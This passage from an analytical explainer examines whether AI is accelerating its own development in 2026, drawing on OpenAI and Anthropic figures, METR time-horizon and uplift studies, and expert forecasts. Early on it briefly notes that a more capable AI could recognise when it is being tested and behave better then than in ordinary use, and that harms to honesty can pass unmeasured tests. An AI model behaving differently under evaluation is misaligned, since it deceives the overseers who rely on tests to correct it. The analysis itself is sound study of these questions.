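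Tests can also be too strict. If they stop half of the harmful changes but also reject a third of the good ones, the average gain falls to zero. Developers can also reverse changes after release. If they undo half of the harmful changes that get past the tests, the lasting gain rises from 0.4 to 0.8 points per change, although users suffer in the meantime. OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update worked this way, as did the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of older agents.

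As good ideas become harder to find, testing has to improve just to prevent a decline. The table uses the same gain of 2 and loss of 4, and the assumption that tests reject no good changes.

| Share of proposed changes that help | Average result without tests | Share of harmful changes that tests must stop to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.4 | 25% |
| 50% | −1.0 | 50% |
| 40% | −1.6 | 67% |
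| 20% | −2.8 | 87.5% |

More capable AI could shift this balance in either direction. It could find faults that earlier models missed, as Opus 4.7 did, or it could recognise when it is being tested and behave better then than in ordinary use.

The calculation also assumes that every harmful change is equally easy to catch, but some, like the GPT-4o update, are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the harmful changes damage programming skill, which the tests measure perfectly, and half damage honesty, which the tests do not measure at all. All the good changes improve programming. The tests still stop half of the harmful changes, and the combined score still rises by 0.4 points per change. But over 100 changes, programming gains 120 points while honesty loses 80, and developers who look only at their test results see only the gain.

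## AI research carried out by AI in 2026

The agents that rewrote their own code used a fixed model and at most tens of thousands of dollars of computing. OpenAI and Anthropic use agents throughout the process of building their next models, on a much larger scale, and both have published figures on this. It is the largest real case in which gains in AI capability might be compounding. The figures are strong evidence that AI speeds up parts of AI research, but much weaker evidence that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

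### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 46 per cent of the time in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems, but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

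OpenAI described the basic method in an earlier *Research acceleration* report in September. An AI system reads the records of researchers' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear. If agents succeed on 40 tasks out of 100, fail on 40, and the outcome of the other 20 is unclear, the reported success rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

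A larger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these choices may have changed. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 80 per cent on routine tasks and 10 per cent on unusual ones. The overall rate is 24 per cent if a fifth of the delegated tasks are routine, and 45 per cent if half are. A change in delegation could therefore produce almost the whole rise without any improvement in the agents. It could also hide an improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work.

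An agent's success rate also doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, briefing the agent and checking its work take half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless. At a success rate of 23 per cent, delegating the task saves an average of 11 minutes. At 46 per cent, it saves 53 minutes. On tasks of this kind, doubling the success rate can therefore more than quadruple the time saved.

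OpenAI's other figures mostly measure activity. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, but switching to more expensive models can account for part of such an increase. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, though nobody suggests that research sped up by that much.

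OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive, since 60 people with agents would do at least as much as 100 without them. But the question was hypothetical, and METR (2026) criticised a similar survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research also showed that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

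In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that agents are starting to contribute ideas as well as labour, though the evidence is a few people's recollections.

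### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures AI models in a way that allows comparisons between companies. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model's success rate is 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this figure as the model's time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

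*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on the older set in March 2025.

Steady doubling alone is not evidence of compounding, because the shape of the trend depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. A shortening doubling time is stronger evidence. METR (2026) estimated in January that the long-run doubling time was about 196 days. The trend has become steeper, but METR has also changed the tasks, and newer models learned far more than earlier ones from training on scored attempts.

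METR finds capabilities increasingly hard to measure because models can now do most of its test tasks, and a model that passes nearly every task gives little information about its limit. Long tasks are scarce because someone has to pay experts to spend days on them. For some tasks, METR has only guessed how long a human would take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours of human work, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

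These problems affect the length of the horizon more than its rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor cancels out when one model's horizon is divided by another's. The error would not cancel out if METR had used faster people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

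Some work that matters for AI research has no automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but on coding and optimisation tasks the models already usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

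### Anthropic's code and its pace of progress

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that AI was already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from less than 5 per cent before the first release of Claude Code. Favaro and Clark do not say that AI can yet design its own successor. They consider alignment and choosing good research problems the hardest parts for it.

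Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that writing eight times as much code need not mean doing eight times as much research, though others there disagree with the assumptions. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that they are writing more code per project, perhaps by testing ideas that were not worth the effort before. The extra code has some value, but probably less per line than the code people wrote when coding took longer.

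Anthropic has since tried to measure research more directly. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three indicators that the public should be able to follow. The estimate weights tasks by the time they take people, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. If the tasks Claude led took people no time and everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast.

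The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

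Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

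METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR stressed that the guess was very uncertain. Outsiders can't examine it properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reported that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

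The result also depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a steady pace with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic's own account was close to METR's, but the company presented it differently. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two.

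Pretraining loss is another way to track progress. It measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns from scored attempts. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss does not depend on a choice of test questions, but it does not capture anything a model learns later, including much of its skill at coding and science. If the recent acceleration came mainly from later training, it might not appear in the loss curve.

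### Why faster progress does not prove compounding

Companies can speed up research by spending more. If research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of staff and computing power, a company that increases its staff by 50 per cent and triples its computing power has about 2.1 times the effort, even if AI contributes nothing. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

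Steady growth in spending would not explain METR's result, however, because companies were adding staff and computers in the earlier period too. Staff and computers can explain an acceleration only if they grew faster than before or became more productive. A new method can also make progress easier for a while. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

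Even a speed-up caused entirely by AI might not compound. Imagine a company whose models used to gain 10 points a year and now, thanks to agents, gain 20. If better agents don't speed up research any further, the models will gain 20 points in each of the next two years. If the gains compound, they might gain 30 and then 45. The first year looks the same in both cases, and METR's comparison covers only about one year.

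Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from the assessment that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than Davidson had thought, but that progress is only moderately more likely to keep accelerating afterwards with computing power held fixed. Such acceleration requires a loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces an even more capable model.

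Davidson finds the first step much stronger than expected. For the second step, a doubling of speed without a severe shortage of computing power refutes the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. The evidence on the third step is ambiguous, because the less AI contributed to the acceleration, the more other research effort must have achieved. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI raised productivity by about 9 per cent per index point, below the threshold of 15 per cent, but they used older data and the answer might be different now.

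### Experiments that change only the AI

To separate these causes, a company would have to keep staff, computing power and time the same and change only the AI. It could randomly assign similar research teams to work with no agents, last year's agents or this year's agents, and have each team try to improve the training of a small model. Comparing the groups' results would show how much AI contributes. To test for compounding, the company would use the best group's discoveries to build the next model, give that model to new teams, and see whether they found the next improvement of similar size with less time or computing power. No company has published an experiment like this.

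*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent.

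METR reported a second trial in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR had reason to think these figures were too low, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. It also becomes harder to find people willing to work without AI as the tools improve.

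METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this difficulty by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

The pilot is closer to a test of compounding than any of the company figures, because the newer model helped people make a similar improvement to AI software in less time. But it used only one task, with an easily measured result. If such tasks took up 40 per cent of researchers' time and the newer model helped with nothing else, research overall would go only about 1.2 times as fast. The pilot also cannot show whether the next model will bring another 1.8-fold speed-up or a smaller one.

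### Forecasts and the gap between checkable and open-ended work

Recent forecasts have often been too low, though the record is mixed. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and by March considered this much too cautious. But the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original prediction, although the new tasks are harder and the two figures are not strictly comparable.

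Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. Clark gives a chance of more than 60 per cent that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

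The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Patel disagree more about dates than about whether an explosion is possible. A 20 per cent chance within about two years is high for such an event. Patel could also be right about AI researchers even if their work did not lead to an explosion.

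Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether AI's progress in mathematics will extend to everything else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work, and argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI's effects are felt. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. METR's judgement tasks and the complaints of OpenAI's researchers support their view.

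Even checkable work can create a backlog for people to review. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics in October, then withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others on the same day.

But much of AI research produces results that can be checked, so agents could speed it up while remaining poor at open-ended work. The disagreement is then about how far the speedup would go before someone had to choose a new direction. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output, and that people set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.
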